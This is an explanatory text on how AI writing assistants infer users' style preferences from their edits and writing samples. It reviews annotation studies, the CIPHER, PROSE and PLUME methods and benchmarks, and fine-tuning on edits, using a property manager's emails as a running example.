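When annotators must choose one reason for an edit, two people who see the same two good reasons may pick different ones. Some of the measured disagreement could therefore be between people who understood the edit the same way.

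### Automatic labelling

Developers can't pay several people to label every edit that users make, so researchers have trained programs to do it. They usually score these programs by *accuracy*, the share of edits labelled correctly, or by *F1*, which combines the share of a program's labels that are right with the share of cases it finds. A perfect F1 score is 1.

Du and colleagues trained a classifier based on RoBERTa, a language model that is older and much smaller than today's LLMs. It scored 0.80 for fluency, 0.69 for clarity and 0.32 for coherence. It scored only 0.13 for style because it found just 7% of the style edits, though its few style labels were all correct. The researchers attribute this mainly to having only 128 examples of style edits. A system that learns a user's taste needs to recognize style edits more than fluency edits, because most users want correct grammar.

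Ruan and colleagues gave an LLM, the largest version of Llama 2, a handful of labelled edits as examples and tested how well it labelled others. Its accuracy was 0.70. Always answering "fact or evidence" would have given about 0.45, because that was the label's share of the collection. The model often mistook other edits for clarity edits, and like the human annotators, it confused facts with claims. In one trial on revised sentences, accuracy was 0.62 when each example gave the label before an explanation and 0.53 when the explanation came first. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

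The test has a more basic limit that a better model would not remove, because Ruan and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched the label most annotators chose. A model could therefore score perfectly without ever identifying the writer's reason, and lose points for identifying a reason the annotators had missed.

### When readers agree and the writer doesn't

Suppose several readers use the probabilities from the earlier example, in which the manager cut the opening and left a long paragraph alone, and each picks the most likely reason. They will all agree on plain tone, which had a probability of 41%, but they will be wrong about 59% of the managers who behave this way. Adding readers won't reduce this error, because they share the same evidence and assumptions.

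In one real case, a clinician wrote "low suspicion for lupus" in a medical note for legal protection. A panel of readers could easily have all agreed, wrongly, that the hedge was a medical correction.

To find such errors, researchers need the writer's own account. Wikipedia editors can give one in a short comment when they save a change. Yang and colleagues searched these comments for words such as "neutral" to find more examples of rare reasons. They did not trust the comments as labels, because editors may leave the field empty, mention only one of several reasons, or write something inaccurate. Instead, one of the researchers labelled the extra revisions by hand.

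The comments helped their automatic classifiers predict the annotators' labels. A classifier that used everything except the comments reached an F1 of 0.58, and adding the comments raised this to 0.62. One that used only simple features of the comments, such as length and keywords, reached 0.53. These scores don't show whether the annotator or the comment was right when the two differed.

Asthana, Tobar Thommel and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison in *Automatically Labeling Low Quality Content on Wikipedia* (2021). They wrote rules to pick out past edits that added a citation, clarified a statement or removed bias. An edit counted as removing bias only if the editor's comment contained "POV" (short for "point of view") or "pointy". It also had to change only one line, so that it was clear what the comment referred to. Nine Wikipedia editors then labelled 434 past edits without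 relying on these rules.

The researchers compared their rules' output with the nine editors' labels and concluded that the rules worked well. They also found a lot of ambiguity in the labels, which suggests that even Wikipedia editors can find it hard to tell what someone else's edit was for. The comment an editor leaves with an edit isn't proof of its purpose either, since "POV" may also be a convenient way to justify a deletion to other editors.

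The comments were still useful for training models. Asthana and colleagues trained existing models to find biased sentences, using sentences that editors had changed with such a comment as examples. The models' F1 scores were 22% higher than when they were trained on labels from earlier methods.

Evidence from professional editors is more encouraging. For *Towards Automated Document Revision* (2022), three editors independently revised the same 64 papers and added their reasons where appropriate. They chose overlapping passages only about 30% of the time, but when they did, their labels matched about 80% of the time. They were labelling their own edits. But the 80% figure covers only passages that at least two editors wanted to change, which probably had the most obvious faults. It excludes passages that only one editor disliked, where personal taste is most likely to matter.

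Authors usually tell peer reviewers what they changed and why. Ruan and colleagues linked reviewers' requests to the edits that followed, which shows what prompted some of the changes. But they had too few replies from authors, so their annotators wrote the summaries of the edits instead.

Before the third draft, Kashefi and colleagues showed most of the writers labels for their earlier changes and asked whether they agreed. The collection includes the answers, and the researchers propose using them to study how the labels differ from what the writers intended. These answers still need careful reading, because one group saw only whether each change was about content or surface. A student who replaced a word to sound less aggressive could truthfully accept "surface", and even the finer label "word usage", without revealing why the first word had seemed too aggressive.

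## CIPHER, which writes down a preference after each edit

Gao and colleagues developed CIPHER, an algorithm for the PRELUDE framework. After a user revises a draft, CIPHER prompts a language model to infer the user's preferences from the revision and describe them in free text, rather than pick a reason from a fixed list as annotators do. CIPHER stores the description for use in later drafts.

PRELUDE defines learning from edits as the problem of guessing preference descriptions that keep an LLM assistant's total edit distance low. Gao and colleagues left the model itself unchanged because training a separate version of a large model for every user would be expensive, and further training could undo the safety properties that the developer tested before release.

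Other researchers have since reused the framework or its two test tasks, summarizing articles and writing emails from notes. In *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) kept the written descriptions of preferences but inferred them from texts users write themselves. Misra and colleagues used the same tasks to study fine-tuning.

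### One round, step by step

Suppose the property manager has been using CIPHER for a few weeks and now asks for the laundry email.

1. CIPHER converts the request and notes into a list of numbers that represents their content. It then finds the k past contexts with the most similar lists. Gao and colleagues tried k = 1 and k = 5.
2. If k is 1, CIPHER takes the preference description stored with that context. If k is larger, it asks the language model to merge the k descriptions into one short phrase.
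3. The model writes the draft, with this phrase in its instructions.
4. The manager revises the draft, and CIPHER calculates the edit distance.
5. If the distance is no greater than a threshold, δ, CIPHER stores the phrase it has just used alongside the new context.
6. If the distance is greater than δ, CIPHER shows the model the draft and the revised text, asks what they reveal about the user's preferences, and stores the answer instead.

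A new user has no stored descriptions to retrieve, so the model writes the first draft without one. Step 5 exists because a model asked to explain a revision with almost no changes would answer that the user has no preference, when the draft may already have satisfied that preference.

The threshold can cause CIPHER to miss small but important edits. If the manager had only inserted "up to" in the heating email, the distance would have been 2. With a threshold of 2 or more, CIPHER would have recorded the draft as a success and would not have tried to infer a preference from the change.

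CIPHER also discards the draft and the revised text, and stores only the description and the numbers for the context. Its records are therefore short and take little computation to use. But if the model misreads an edit, CIPHER can't reinterpret it in light of later edits.

### What CIPHER assumes

In PRELUDE, one hidden preference drives every edit the user makes in a round. This assumption is looser than the robots' rule of one feature per push, because the preference may have several parts, such as "informal, conversational, short, no closing". The formal framework still covers only edits for taste, although Gao and colleagues mention in their abstract that users also edit drafts to make them more correct.

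A second assumption, which Gao and colleagues offer as a conjecture, is that someone could put the preference into words, even if the user never has. This is plausible for a preference like "bullet points", but less plausible when a manager cuts "thrilled" because it sounds wrong and could not say what would sound right.

CIPHER also relies on similar contexts sharing a preference, because it uses similarity to decide where each description applies. If the manager wanted a plain tone in the heating email, CIPHER will use that tone for later requests that resemble it, probably including the laundry email. But a complaint to the company that installed the heating may resemble the heating email even more, because both are about the heating system, and the manager may want a very different tone there. The algorithm also sets no minimum similarity, so if the heating email is the only one on file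 and the manager next asks for a wedding card, CIPHER will use the email's description for the card.

### The heating email in CIPHER's prompt

At step 6, CIPHER prompts the model with the original and revised emails to describe, in a short phrase, the user's "generic preference in terms of writing style and formatting". The prompt includes an instruction to "only recommend those preferences that are widely used". It does not include the manager's notes, so even if they gave 40% as a maximum, the model could not tell that the draft had contradicted them.

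For the manager's two edits, a model's answer might be "concise, plain tone, cautious wording". The wording of the question largely determines which interpretations of the edits can appear in such an answer.

| Reading of the edit | What CIPHER could store |
|---|---|
| Deletion: the manager wants brevity | "Concise" |
| Deletion: the manager wants a plainer tone | "Plain tone" |
| Deletion: the manager dislikes "thrilled to announce" | Probably nothing, since this is neither generic nor widely used |
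| Deletion: the heating news was already out | Nothing about the news; probably "concise" or "plain tone", wrongly |
| "Up to": 40% was a maximum | Nothing about the figure; perhaps "cautious wording", wrongly |
| "Up to": the manager prefers cautious claims | "Cautious wording" |

The question gives the factual reading a prior probability close to zero before the model has seen either email. A model could still ignore the question and mention the figure, but nothing in the prompt encourages it to.

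If the model's output is "cautious wording", the laundry email may contain "up to 30% less water" even though 30% is the measured average. If the manager notices and deletes "up to", the distance is 2 again, so CIPHER may count the draft as a success and store "cautious wording" a second time. If the manager doesn't notice, CIPHER will certainly do both. If the manager later asks for another email about the heating, the same description may produce "up to 40%", which is correct. The manager would leave it alone, and CIPHER would seem to have interpreted the original edit correctly.

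The paper's own example is similarly ambiguous. A user receives a one-paragraph summary of an article about farming and turns it into three bullet points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a preference for bullet points, but the user also shortened the wording, changing "It began thousands of years ago" to "Originated thousands of years ago". A system that learned only "bullet points" would keep producing sentences that this user might want to shorten.

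### Two hundred rounds with a simulated user

To measure how well CIPHER inferred preferences, Gao and colleagues needed a user whose preferences they already knew, so they had GPT-4 act as the user. GPT-4 also wrote the drafts and the descriptions. Each run had 200 rounds. The articles to summarize came from five sources (news, Reddit posts, Wikipedia, research paper abstracts and film reviews), and the notes for emails came from four (personal problems, peer reviews, tweets about papers and paper summaries). Each source was used equally often, for 40 summaries or 50 emails, and the order was mixed.

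The simulated user had a different preference for each source, and CIPHER was not given the source of a text. For news, the user wanted summaries for young children, with storytelling, short sentences and playful language. For film reviews, it wanted direct, concise questions and answers. For emails about personal problems, it wanted a short, informal text without a closing. All nine preferences concern how a text should be written, not whether it is accurate.

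GPT-4 simulated the user in two stages. It first judged whether the draft suited the preference, then revised the draft only if it didn't. The researchers added the first stage because GPT-4 always changed something when they simply asked it to edit, even if the draft already suited the preference. In the second stage GPT-4 was given the draft and the preference but not the article or the notes, so it couldn't check the draft's facts against them. The experiment therefore can't show how often CIPHER would wrongly record a factual correction as a preference.

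Gao and colleagues compared CIPHER with several simpler methods and with a system that knew the true preference. They tested four versions of CIPHER, which used either one or five past contexts and turned contexts into numbers with either MPNET or BERT, two older language models. In the table below, accuracy is the share of rounds in which the description used for the draft was closer in meaning to the preference for the correct source than to the preference for any other source. Guessing would give 20% for summaries and 25% for emails. The edit distances are totals over 200 rounds, averaged over three runs.

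| Method | Summaries: edit distance | Summaries: accuracy | Emails: edit distance | Emails: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | – | 31,103 | – |
| One description from the first five rounds | 65,218 | 21.8% | 24,562 | 26.3% |
| One description, updated every round | 57,915 | 23.3% | 26,852 | 24.3% |
| Five similar past edits as examples (MPNET) | 38,560 | – | 32,405 | – |
| CIPHER, one context, MPNET | 33,926 | 52.0% | 10,781 | 43.5% |
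| CIPHER, five contexts, MPNET | 32,974 | 47.8% | 10,058 | 46.7% |
| CIPHER, one context, BERT | 37,637 | 56.5% | 12,634 | 48.7% |
| CIPHER, five contexts, BERT | 35,811 | 47.8% | 8,391 | 36.3% |
| True preference given | 6,573 | 100% | 1,851 | 100% |

The best version of CIPHER reduced the simulated user's edits to summaries by about a third, from 241 tokens per summary to 165, compared with 33 when the model had the true preference. On emails, the best version reduced edits by 73%, from 156 tokens per email to 42, compared with 9 with the true preference. CIPHER thus closed about 37% of the gap between no learning and perfect knowledge on summaries, and about 78% on emails. There were four versions, and a different one did best on each task. A developer who chose five contexts and MPNET for both tasks would have reduced email edits by 68%.

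CIPHER also used fairly few tokens. On summaries, the version with five contexts and MPNET used about 300,000 tokens per run, twice as many as a run without learning. Showing the model five past edits as examples used about 800,000, because each example contains a whole draft and its revision. Those examples helped with summaries but did almost nothing for emails.

### When one description covers everything

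Two of the simpler methods tried to find a single description that fitted all of the user's texts. One inferred it from the edits in the first five rounds and used it for the other 195. On summaries, this led to 35% more editing than no learning. The result varied a lot between runs, probably because it depended heavily on which five texts came first.

The other method inferred a new description every round from all the edits so far. By the end it had 199 revisions, and it still led to 20% more editing than not learning at all. More edits could not fix this, because no single description suits a user who wants news articles turned into fairy tales and Wikipedia articles into bullet points.

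Gao and colleagues suggest that a description makes drafts more specialized than the model's usual output, so a wrong description leaves the user with more to undo. For example, a film review retold as a fairy tale takes more work to turn into questions and answers than an ordinary summary does. On emails, the same two methods cut editing by 21% and 14%. The email preferences conflict less, so a description that suits one source is less likely to ruin a draft for another.

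Even a correct reading of the heating email could do this kind of harm if CIPHER applied "concise, plain tone" to the wedding card.

CIPHER treats every stored description as equally lasting, so it guards against this only through retrieval. Some newer systems add a separate check. *MindMemOS* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, assesses whether a user's correction is likely to persist before storing a lasting rule, partly to avoid overgeneralizing from temporary feedback.

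Retrieval worked fairly well on summaries. Depending on the version, 66% to 82% of the past contexts CIPHER retrieved came from the right source. News stories, film reviews and research abstracts have different subjects and vocabulary, so similar content was a good sign of a shared preference.

### Where the descriptions went wrong

Gao and colleagues manually reviewed the failures on summaries for the version of CIPHER with five contexts and MPNET. Most occurred at step 6, when the model had to explain a revision. Its descriptions were usually incomplete rather than completely wrong. It often missed that the user wanted a text to be "brief" or to have "short sentences", although it picked up related words such as "concise". It also had trouble with subtler preferences, such as "immersive" or "inquisitive", and often failed to notice that the user wanted a story told in the second person.

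The researchers say the revised text sometimes clearly showed a preference that the model missed. But in other cases, the simulated user's edits may be part of the problem. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 revised a news report about a jewel robbery for a user who wanted short sentences. The revision opens with a 33-word sentence, longer than any in the draft, so a reader could not infer a preference for short sentences from it.

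Merging caused a different kind of error. When some of the retrieved descriptions contained "second-person narrative" and others just "narrative" or "narration", the merged phrase often left out the second person. The merging prompt specifies the "most represented" preferences, so a detail that appears in only some descriptions tends to disappear, leaving a vaguer reason than the one the model had already found. Merging also has a benefit, because one description from the wrong source rarely matters when the other four agree.

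The samples of learned descriptions also contain features that seem to belong to other sources. The user wanted questions and answers for film reviews, but in round 19 CIPHER's description for a Wikipedia page combined bullet points with a "Narrative Q&A Style". By round 124 the sampled description no longer mentioned questions and answers. For research abstracts the user wanted something like a tweet, with emojis, but the sampled descriptions from rounds 20, 111 and 193 all include bullet points. The rule at step 5 could help preserve such an error, because if the simulated user accepts a tweet with bullet points, CIPHER stores "bullet points" again as though the user had asked for them.

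A current model would probably explain edits better than GPT-4 did, but given the same prompt, it would still have to answer a question about style without seeing the notes.

### Fewer edits, but from which preference?

For emails, the past contexts that CIPHER retrieved came from the right source 25% to 27% of the time, and choosing at random would have given 25%. Editing still fell by 59% to 73%, depending on the version, even though CIPHER was supposed to reduce edits by matching each preference to the emails it applied to.

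The accuracy figures make this harder to explain. CIPHER's email descriptions were closest to the right preference in 36% to 49% of rounds, but that figure should also have been about 25% if the retrieved contexts had nothing to do with the current source. Perhaps CIPHER often retrieved from a wrong source whose description was still closest to the right preference, which could happen if several of the preferences are similar. The paper does not reconcile the two results.

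Step 5 may also have helped. Every time a draft needs few changes, CIPHER stores another copy of the description used to write it. Descriptions that the simulated user tolerates therefore multiply, so even a random choice is more likely to pick one. A phrase such as "short, clear and positive" could spread to all four sources this way and save a lot of editing without exactly matching the preferences for any of them. This is speculation, and there is some evidence against it. If it were right, the share of drafts that needed no edits should have risen steadily, but Gao and colleagues saw only a small increase.

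Less editing shows that the user had less to change, which is valuable in itself and may be all a busy manager cares about. It does not prove that the system has found the right reason for the edits. A vague description that is acceptable everywhere can reduce editing just as much, and so can a wrong one that happens to produce the right words, as "cautious wording" does for the heating system.

Of the four versions of CIPHER, the one with the highest accuracy also had the highest edit distance on both tasks. On emails, the version with the lowest edit distance had the lowest accuracy. Three runs are too few to conclude that better descriptions lead to more editing. However, *PREDICT* (2024) and Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also found only a weak link between accuracy and edit distance on these tasks, with a correlation of −0.43 in the later study.

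### Tests with people

Gao and colleagues also ran two small tests on summaries with people they knew. In the first, seven people compared 15 pairs of summaries, and the summary with more votes won. CIPHER beat the method that shows past edits as examples in 11 of the 15 pairs (73.3%). The paper reports that CIPHER won 23.7% of pairs against the system that knew the true preference. No whole number of wins out of 15 gives that percentage, but CIPHER probably won three or four.

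In the second test, three people edited 20 summaries without knowing which system had written each one. On average, each person changed a total of 211 tokens in CIPHER's summaries and 98 in those from the system with the true preference. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 76.7% of the others. If each system supplied half of the summaries, each person changed about 21 tokens per CIPHER summary, while the simulated user changed about 165 per summary over the full 200 rounds. Some of the difference may come from CIPHER's weaker early drafts, but people may also rewrite less than GPT-4 does.

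The systems ranked in the same order as with the simulated user, which is some reassurance that the drafts fit the intended styles. But the researchers told participants in both tests which style to prefer, and told those in the second to leave a text alone if it already had that style. Nobody was editing a message they needed to send, so they had no circumstances of their own to take into account, such as a phone call from an installer. The tests measure whether CIPHER's summaries suit a preference the researchers chose, and can't show whether CIPHER would recognize a person's own reasons for an edit.

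In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) came a little closer to ordinary use by giving 30 people a target audience and letting them decide how to revise the summaries for it. The model correctly inferred that a user had shortened the text, but its descriptions contained very little about which parts the user had removed or why.

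## PROSE, which tests a guessed preference on several texts

CIPHER stores a model's explanation of an edit without checking it against anything else the user has written. PROSE, which Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues built on CIPHER, adds two checks. It writes a text based on the guessed preference and compares it with the user's own, then checks each part of the guess against other texts by the same user.

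### Explaining either choice

These checks matter because language models can find a plausible reason for almost any preference. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) gave models a question and two answers and asked for a one-sentence *persona*, a description of someone who would prefer the first answer. They then swapped the answers so the model had to explain the opposite choice. They did this for 300 pairs from each of four collections where people had already picked a favourite.

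The researchers counted a persona as accurate if GPT-4o, given the persona, picked the answer that persona was meant to explain. The largest Llama 3.1 model's personas reached 91% accuracy, and were only about six points less accurate when explaining a preference for the unpopular answer. Three doctoral students rated 80 personas and found those for both popular and unpopular answers plausible, though they expected the personas for unpopular answers to fit fewer people.

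A persona can pass this test without describing the user's real reason. In the paper's example, a user asks what to eat tonight and prefers "Pizza!" to "Go eat steak". The user may like vegetarian food, enthusiasm or brevity, and any of the three would explain that choice. A further choice could help separate them, for instance between "Steak!" and a long, calm recommendation of vegetable curry. If the user picks the steak, vegetarian food becomes an unlikely reason, but the choice doesn't show whether the user likes enthusiasm or brevity.

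Such explanations also sway models. When Balepur and colleagues showed models the personas for both answers, the models changed their preference 36% of the time if they had first picked the popular answer and 49% of the time if they had picked the other one.

If the manager had kept "We are thrilled to announce that", a model could have explained that just as easily, perhaps by describing someone who enjoys sharing good news. Its explanation of the deletion is therefore weak evidence of the manager's reason. This is less of a problem for Balepur and colleagues, who used the personas to train models to follow needs that users state. A persona can be useful for that even if it doesn't match anyone's actual reason. The researchers still list inferring from a single example as a limitation, and suggest that several examples might show that someone wants short answers about news and long ones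 about food.

### One round of PROSE

PROSE learns from texts that users write themselves, not from edits. Suppose the manager writes the heating email from the notes, without seeing a draft, and the system receives the notes and the email.

1. PROSE retrieves up to three similar tasks from the past and merges the preferences stored with them into one description. It uses this description to write its own version of the email.
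2. If the two versions differ, a language model compares them and revises the description.
3. PROSE writes the email again from the revised description and repeats the comparison. It stops when the versions match exactly, when the description stops changing, or after a set number of revisions (five in the main experiments).
4. The model splits all the descriptions from these attempts into parts, such as "use emojis".
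5. The model scores each part against the earlier texts that PROSE retrieved, and PROSE drops any part whose average score is too low.
6. PROSE stores the task, the manager's email and the remaining parts.

At step 5, the model chooses one of five verdicts for each text, from "strongly contradicts the preference" (−2) through neutral (0) to "strongly confirms the preference" (+2). After trying several values, the researchers set the minimum average at 0.25 for the smallest model, 0.5 for two others and 0.75 for the fourth. *PREDICT*, an earlier version of the method, drops a part only after checking it against at least two texts, so that one bad verdict can't remove a correct preference.

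One purpose of the scoring is to correct for revisions that fit the description too closely to one text. In one of the paper's examples, the simulated user wanted summaries in the style of a podcast, with archaic language, personification and a question-and-answer structure. The model's first description mentioned archaic language but not podcasts, and its second added podcasts. By the fifth attempt, the model had also added titles "evoking transformation and mystery" and an ending with "harmony and enlightenment", neither of which was among the user's preferences.

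### Three emails from the manager

Suppose the manager has written three emails by hand, and PROSE retrieves all of them when a fourth arrives. The first is the heating email with "up to 40%" and no thrilled opening. The second reads, "The laundry room will reopen on Monday, with machines that use 30% less water." The third takes 400 words to explain the stages of a lift repair, in a plain tone and without any figures. A model might score four possible preferences like this:

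| Part of the description | Heating | Laundry | Lift | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a plain tone | +2 | +2 | +2 | 2.00 |
| Be concise | +2 | +1 | −2 | 0.33 |
| Put "up to" before figures | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Avoid "thrilled to announce" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

With a minimum of 0.5, PROSE keeps only the plain tone. The lift email rules out brevity, although a minimum of 0.25 would keep it. The laundry email rules out a general habit of writing "up to", so PROSE would not add the words to the next measured average. It also makes it less likely that the opening is missing because the news was old, since the reopening was new and the manager still announced it plainly. PROSE would probably never consider that reason, because its prompts are about how the user writes.

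The three emails do not show whether the user prefers a plain tone or only dislikes the phrase "thrilled to announce", because all three are plain and none contains the phrase. In the table, PROSE drops the dislike of the phrase only because the model treats a missing phrase as neutral. If the model treated the absence as confirmation, PROSE would keep both explanations. More emails of this kind would not help, just as ten identical deletions did not show whether the user wanted brevity or a plain tone. An invitation to a summer party that began "We can't wait to see you all" would help, because it contradicts a preference for a plain tone but not a dislike of the phrase. The emails also do not show whether the user prefers a plain tone with other readers, since all three went to tenants.

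PROSE can keep "up to" as a preference by coincidence. If the supplier of the washing machines had also quoted a maximum, and the manager had correctly written "up to 30%", the average for "up to" would be 1.33, high enough for PROSE to keep it. The notes could show that both figures were maximums, and PROSE, unlike CIPHER, gives the notes to the model when it compares the two texts at step 2. But PROSE omits them at step 5, so the model has only the repeated words as evidence when it checks the preference.

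### Texts written without a draft

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues avoid using edits partly because a draft influences the user's final text. In their example, a system wrongly guesses that a user wants an article about hot dogs summarized as questions and answers. The simulated user wants a text for young children, so it makes the wording childlike but keeps the questions. A system that learns from the revised text may treat the question-and-answer structure as a preference, though the user never wanted it. When the same simulated user wrote the summary from scratch, it used no questions.

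When a user leaves words in a draft unchanged, such as "will cut", it is unclear whether they prefer those words. A text the user writes from scratch also avoids this doubt, because the user chose every word.

However, this method loses the evidence a deletion gives about what the user would not send. PROSE compares the manager's email with a draft the manager never saw, so a difference between the two does not show that the manager rejected anything. If the draft includes "We are thrilled to announce that" and the email does not, the manager may not have thought of the phrase.

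The manager also has to write the whole email, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save. Using emails they wrote before they had the assistant would take no extra effort, but PROSE needs the notes behind those emails to write its own versions, and the notes may no longer exist. Old emails can also be private. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues recommend using such methods only with the user's explicit consent.

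### Replacing the test as well as the method

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues raised several objections to PRELUDE's tests, including the influence of drafts. They also checked whether its two measures, accuracy and edit distance, agreed. For each topic, they had a model write from every possible subset of the simulated user's true preferences, then compared the two measures. If both worked well, more accurate descriptions would lead to much less editing. The correlation was −0.47 for summaries, −0.26 for emails and −0.43 overall, which they consider weak because its magnitude is below 0.5.

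According to the PROSE paper, accuracy does not separate partial descriptions of a preference from complete ones, and edit distance varies even between texts written from the same instructions. Two haiku about hot dogs were 17 edits apart, while the first was only 16 edits from a one-sentence summary that wasn't a poem.

The researchers also ran several methods on PRELUDE and told each one which source a text came from. On this test, a system could save most of the editing even though its descriptions nearly always pointed to the wrong preference. On emails, PROSE reduced the average edit distance from 48 to 14, but its descriptions were closest to the right preference only 1% of the time, compared with 25% for a system that learned nothing. The one-context version of CIPHER had similar results, with a distance of 12 and an accuracy of 3%.

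The preferences themselves were part of the problem. "Short", "brief" or "concise" appeared in four of the five sets for summaries, and models tend to write clearly whether or not a user asks them to. PRELUDE's simulated user also made a yes-or-no decision to edit each draft, so a draft that met 65% of the user's preferences could go unedited, with no penalty to the system.

The replacement benchmark, PLUME, keeps the same writing tasks but has the simulated user and the system write separately. Each user has four preferences that differ from what a model would do by default. One user wants summaries with a step-by-step structure, a simile, ampersands instead of "and", and the style of a children's book. Another wants emails that are blatantly sarcastic, informal, full of hyperbole and in the third person. These preferences are easier to detect than a manager's wish for a plain tone, but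 less like what most people want from an assistant. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reuses the tasks and preferences to test a method that changes a model's internal activity instead of its instructions.

PLUME also has two new measures. GPT-4o rates how similar the inferred description is to the true preferences, from 0 to 4, and how clearly the system's text shows each true preference, from −2 to +2. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.73 across both tasks, but some of that agreement may come from using GPT-4o as the judge for both. The correlation test also used only subsets of the true preferences, so it shows that the ratings change when preferences are missing, but not whether they change when a system adds wrong ones.

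### Where the 33% came from

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested PROSE with two Qwen2.5 models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. GPT-4o also played the simulated users, five for summaries and four for emails, and each user wrote five texts. The researchers ran every test five times. They also adapted CIPHER to learn from whole texts. The table gives averages over both tasks and all four models. Its third column rescales each score so that 0% is the score with no preferences and 100% is the score with the true preferences.

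| Method | How well texts show the preferences (−2 to +2) | Position on the scale | Similarity of description (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preferences | −1.00 | 0% | – |
| CIPHER, one context | 0.14 | 40% | 1.44 |
| CIPHER, five contexts | 0.09 | 39% | 1.46 |
| One guess with PROSE's prompts | 0.74 | 61% | 1.34 |
| PROSE without verification | 1.02 | 71% | 1.43 |
| PROSE | 1.07 | 73% | 1.49 |
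| User's past texts as examples | 1.37 | 84% | – |
| PROSE and examples together | 1.49 | 88% | 1.37 |
| True preferences | 1.83 | 100% | 3.87 |

CIPHER scored 40% on this scale and PROSE scored 73%, so the 33% improvement the paper claims is a difference of 33 points. A method that works like CIPHER but uses PROSE's prompts reached 61%, so about 21 of those points came from better prompts. The other 12 came from the repeated revisions and the checks on other texts.

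The researchers also removed parts of PROSE to measure each one's effect. Revising the description repeatedly, with a new draft each time, added 14.8 points over a single guess from the user's text alone. Checking each part of the description against other texts added only 1.7 points. That gain is about the size of the statistical error, but the score rose in seven of the eight combinations of model and task, so the effect is probably real.

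Showing a model the user's past texts worked better than PROSE on average, although the two were almost equal with GPT-4o. The claimed gain of up to 9% over examples alone comes from using both together with GPT-4o. Averaged over all four models, the gain was about four points. Examples worked best for preferences about structure, such as writing in the style of a tweet, and PROSE worked best for subtler preferences about tone. PROSE's descriptions of preferences need about a tenth as many prompt tokens as the examples when the system writes a new text, but producing the descriptions takes about six times as many tokens as a single guess.

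Sixteen people also compared texts from four of the preference sets. The combination of PROSE and examples won 69.4% of comparisons with examples alone and 91.8% of comparisons with CIPHER. The researchers had chosen the preferences, as in CIPHER's tests with people.

PROSE's descriptions improved much less than its texts. They scored 1.49 for similarity to the true preferences, between "slightly similar" and "moderately similar", and CIPHER's scored 1.46. CIPHER's were more similar on emails, though PROSE had a clear lead on summaries with GPT-4o. The researchers noticed that models often replaced one broad preference with several imperfect ones. For a user who wanted the style of a tweet, for example, a model might list emojis and one or two hashtags. Such a list can produce the right text without naming what the user wanted. It is also longer. With GPT-4o, PROSE's descriptions had about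 four times as many characters as the true preferences.

The small effect of checking other texts may partly reflect how PLUME scores the results. GPT-4o checks only for the user's true preferences, so a system that also put "up to" before every figure could still get full marks. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't detect irrelevant preferences well. When they read the logs, they found that the check had removed "be concise and direct", which models tend to do anyway, and "include personal details about characters", which fitted only one text. It also made mistakes, such as dropping "use rhetorical questions sparingly" because the user asked a lot of them, when the system should have kept the questions and dropped "sparingly".

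### Preferences that change and habits nobody wants

*PREDICT* states the assumption behind these checks: a preference should appear consistently, "assuming similar contexts and within reasonable time spans". PLUME makes this true by design. Its simulated users have fixed preferences and are told to "heavily emphasize" them in every text. The benchmark also treats each topic as a separate, known user, so the system does not have to work out where a preference applies. The results therefore can't show how PROSE handles a user whose preferences change or depend on the situation.

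Suppose tenants complain that the manager's emails are cold, so the manager starts opening them with a friendly greeting. PROSE may infer a preference for the greeting from the first such email, but drop it after checking it against earlier emails that have none. Once two of the three retrieved emails contain the greeting, scores of +2, +2 and −2 average 0.67, which meets a minimum of 0.5 but not one of 0.75. PROSE retrieves texts by relevance, not by date, so old emails can still lower the average long after the manager has adopted the greeting.

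A feature can also recur without the user wanting it. It may come from a company template or from the subject. For one set of summaries, PROSE inferred "highlight internal conflict", which the researchers marked as wrong but related to what many chat forum posts are about. The feature may also be a habit the user would like to lose. For example, a manager may have started using an assistant because their own emails always ramble, but PROSE would learn to write rambling emails.

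Showing the user the evidence for each inference could help them catch such mistakes. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) uses a prompt to infer researchers' preferences from papers they have written or read. The prompt requires each general claim to cite evidence from several papers, but it also requires five claims in every category and requests only supporting evidence. PROSE's scoring, by contrast, lets the model report that a text contradicts the guess.

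What users say about their preferences is not always a better guide than their behaviour. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, had 50 people make 750 choices about when they would want help with drafting. Participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it did not predict their choices, while the effort of writing the text did. Predictions based on what people said were right 57.7% of the time, compared with 61.3% for predictions based on their choices. The study was about when people want help, not how they want a text to read. Its participants also chose between alternatives, whereas the manager may never have considered an alternative to a habit that runs through all their emails.

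## Training on edits without naming the reason

CIPHER and PROSE both put a guessed preference into words. A developer with thousands of stored edits can instead train the model directly on the edits, but each method of doing so still assumes something about what an edit means. In a NeurIPS 2025 paper, Misra and colleagues compare three of these methods in theory and two of them in experiments.

In this set-up, a developer trains a model on a log of past edits and then deploys it, aiming to minimize later editing. The log can come from one person, if the developer wants to learn that person's taste, or from many.

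### Three uses of one edit

In training, the manager's revision of the heating sentence can be used as a text to imitate, as the preferred version in a preference pair, or as a penalty of 9, the edit distance in words between the original and the revision.

Imitation is supervised fine-tuning. If π(y|x) is the probability that the model writes text y in context x, SFT maximizes the average over the log of:

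> log π(y′|x)

This makes sense if the revised text is what the system should have written. The draft y does not appear in the formula, so the model gets no information about which words the manager rejected.

DPO uses both texts. It maximizes the average of:

> log σ(β log[π(y′|x) ÷ π_ref(y′|x)] − β log[π(y|x) ÷ π_ref(y|x)])

Here π_ref is the original model, which wrote the drafts, and σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. The number β sets how closely training holds the model to the original, so it has a different role from the β in the Boltzmann model. The developer only has to assume that the revised text is better than the draft, and both may be poor. But the formula only rewards making the revised text more likely relative to the draft. If training halves the probability of the revised text and cuts that of the draft to a tenth, this counts as progress, because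 the revised text is now five times as likely relative to the draft as before.

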